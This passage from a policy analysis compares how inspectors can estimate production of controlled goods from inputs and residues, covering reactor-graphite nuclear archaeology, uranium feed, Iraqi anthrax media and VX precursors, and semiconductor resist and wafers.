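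The new range for enriched uranium is narrower than the 2009 projection and lies within it, although the two estimates are for dates two years apart. The top of the new range is still 1.8 times the bottom, after 15 more years of work on a material that experts watch closely.

### Reading production from what it leaves behind

In the 1993 article *Nuclear Archaeology*, American physicist Steve Fetter proposed that inspectors measure permanent parts of a reactor's core instead of adding up what went into the reactor. The neutrons that turn uranium into plutonium also strike these parts and change some of their atoms. The longer the reactor runs and the higher its power, the more atoms change.

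Graphite reactors suit the method because the graphite blocks usually stay in place for the reactor's whole life. The blocks contain traces of other elements, and one isotope of an element may absorb neutrons more readily than another. In the simplest case:

present ratio ÷ original ratio = e^(−σΦ)

Here Φ is the total neutron exposure and σ is the difference in how readily the two isotopes absorb neutrons. Graphite whose ratio has fallen to a quarter of its original value has received twice the exposure of graphite whose ratio has fallen to half. The original ratio is usually the one found in nature, so inspectors don't need to know how much of the trace element the graphite contained. They then use a model of the reactor to estimate plutonium production from the exposure at several points.

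This method avoids most of the problems in the other two cases because it doesn't depend on invoices, knowledge of the opening stock or an honest operator. But inspectors need access to the core, a good model, and confidence that nobody has replaced the parts they sample. Researchers studying Pakistan from abroad don't have access to the core.

Traces that escape from a site usually show what happened there but not how much was produced. International inspectors found uranium-236, which forms in reactors, on centrifuge parts that Pakistan had probably supplied to Iran and Libya. Mian and colleagues took this as a sign that Pakistan had enriched recycled uranium, though that uranium may have come from China. In Iraq, anthrax found in two fermenters at a vaccine plant contradicted the claim that none had been produced there, but it did not show how much had been made.

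### How chipmaking inputs compare

The entries for chip materials draw on the evidence in earlier sections and are rough judgements.

| Input | How fixed is use per unit? | Other uses | Lasting trace at the site | Does supply limit output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth media | Loosely | Hospitals, vaccines | Bacteria in equipment and soil | For some agents |
| Natural uranium | Closely, if the tails are known | Civilian reactors | Tails, spent fuel, reactor parts | Yes, though recycling helps |
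| EUV resist | Loosely | Advanced logic and DRAM | Almost none | Yes, for fabs that depend on EUV |
| ArF resist | Loosely | Chips at many nodes | Almost none | Potentially, in China for now |
| Nitrogen trifluoride | Loosely | Displays, solar cells | Little | Rarely |
| Slurry | Loosely | Nearly all chips | Little | Rarely |
| Blank wafers | Closely | All chips | None once the chips leave | Potentially |

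The physical minimum of natural uranium needed for enrichment is fairly close to the amount actually used. A kilogram of 90% enriched uranium contains 900 g of uranium-235, so making it takes at least 127 kg of natural uranium, even if no uranium-235 is wasted. Actual use is 1.7 times that when the tails contain 0.3% uranium-235.

Fabs have far more room to reduce resist use. Only about 0.06 ml of each coat stayed on the 200 mm wafers that Peterson studied, which corresponds to about 0.14 ml on a 300 mm wafer. Suppose a country receives 14,000 litres of ArF immersion resist and uses it all on wafers that need 35 coats. That is enough for 800,000 wafers at 0.5 ml a coat, or about 3 million with no waste. No fab could get near the higher figure, but nobody knows what the practical limit is.

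Resist has one advantage over uranium, because it spoils. Pakistan had built up a reserve of almost 200 tonnes of uranium by 1998 and could draw on it years later. A fab can stockpile only about a year's resist, so a cut in supply limits its output much sooner. That limit may not last, because Chinese resist makers already have spare capacity and mainly need customers to approve their products, whereas a new uranium mine requires a deposit.

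Fabs also lack an equivalent of reactor graphite. They clean their chambers and replace worn parts, and the wafers that carry the best record of production leave the site. Machine logs may record every wafer pass, but an operator can alter a log much more easily than the isotopes in a graphite block.

The greatest difference from Iraq is that chipmaking materials have far more legitimate use. Iraq imported almost 200 times as much growth media in one year as its hospitals needed, so nobody had to know precisely how much a litre of anthrax required. The hidden wafer line in the earlier example adds only 1.8% to a country's resist use, which is less than even honest fabs' accounts would vary.

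Any amount of a material with no permitted use is evidence of a violation. In September 1995, Iraq admitted making 65 tonnes of a chemical that, according to the United Nations, had no use except in the nerve agent VX, so inspectors could treat it as evidence of a weapons programme. EUV resist would likewise be evidence of a violation if a country had agreed to make no chips with EUV, but not if it had agreed only to limit how many it made.
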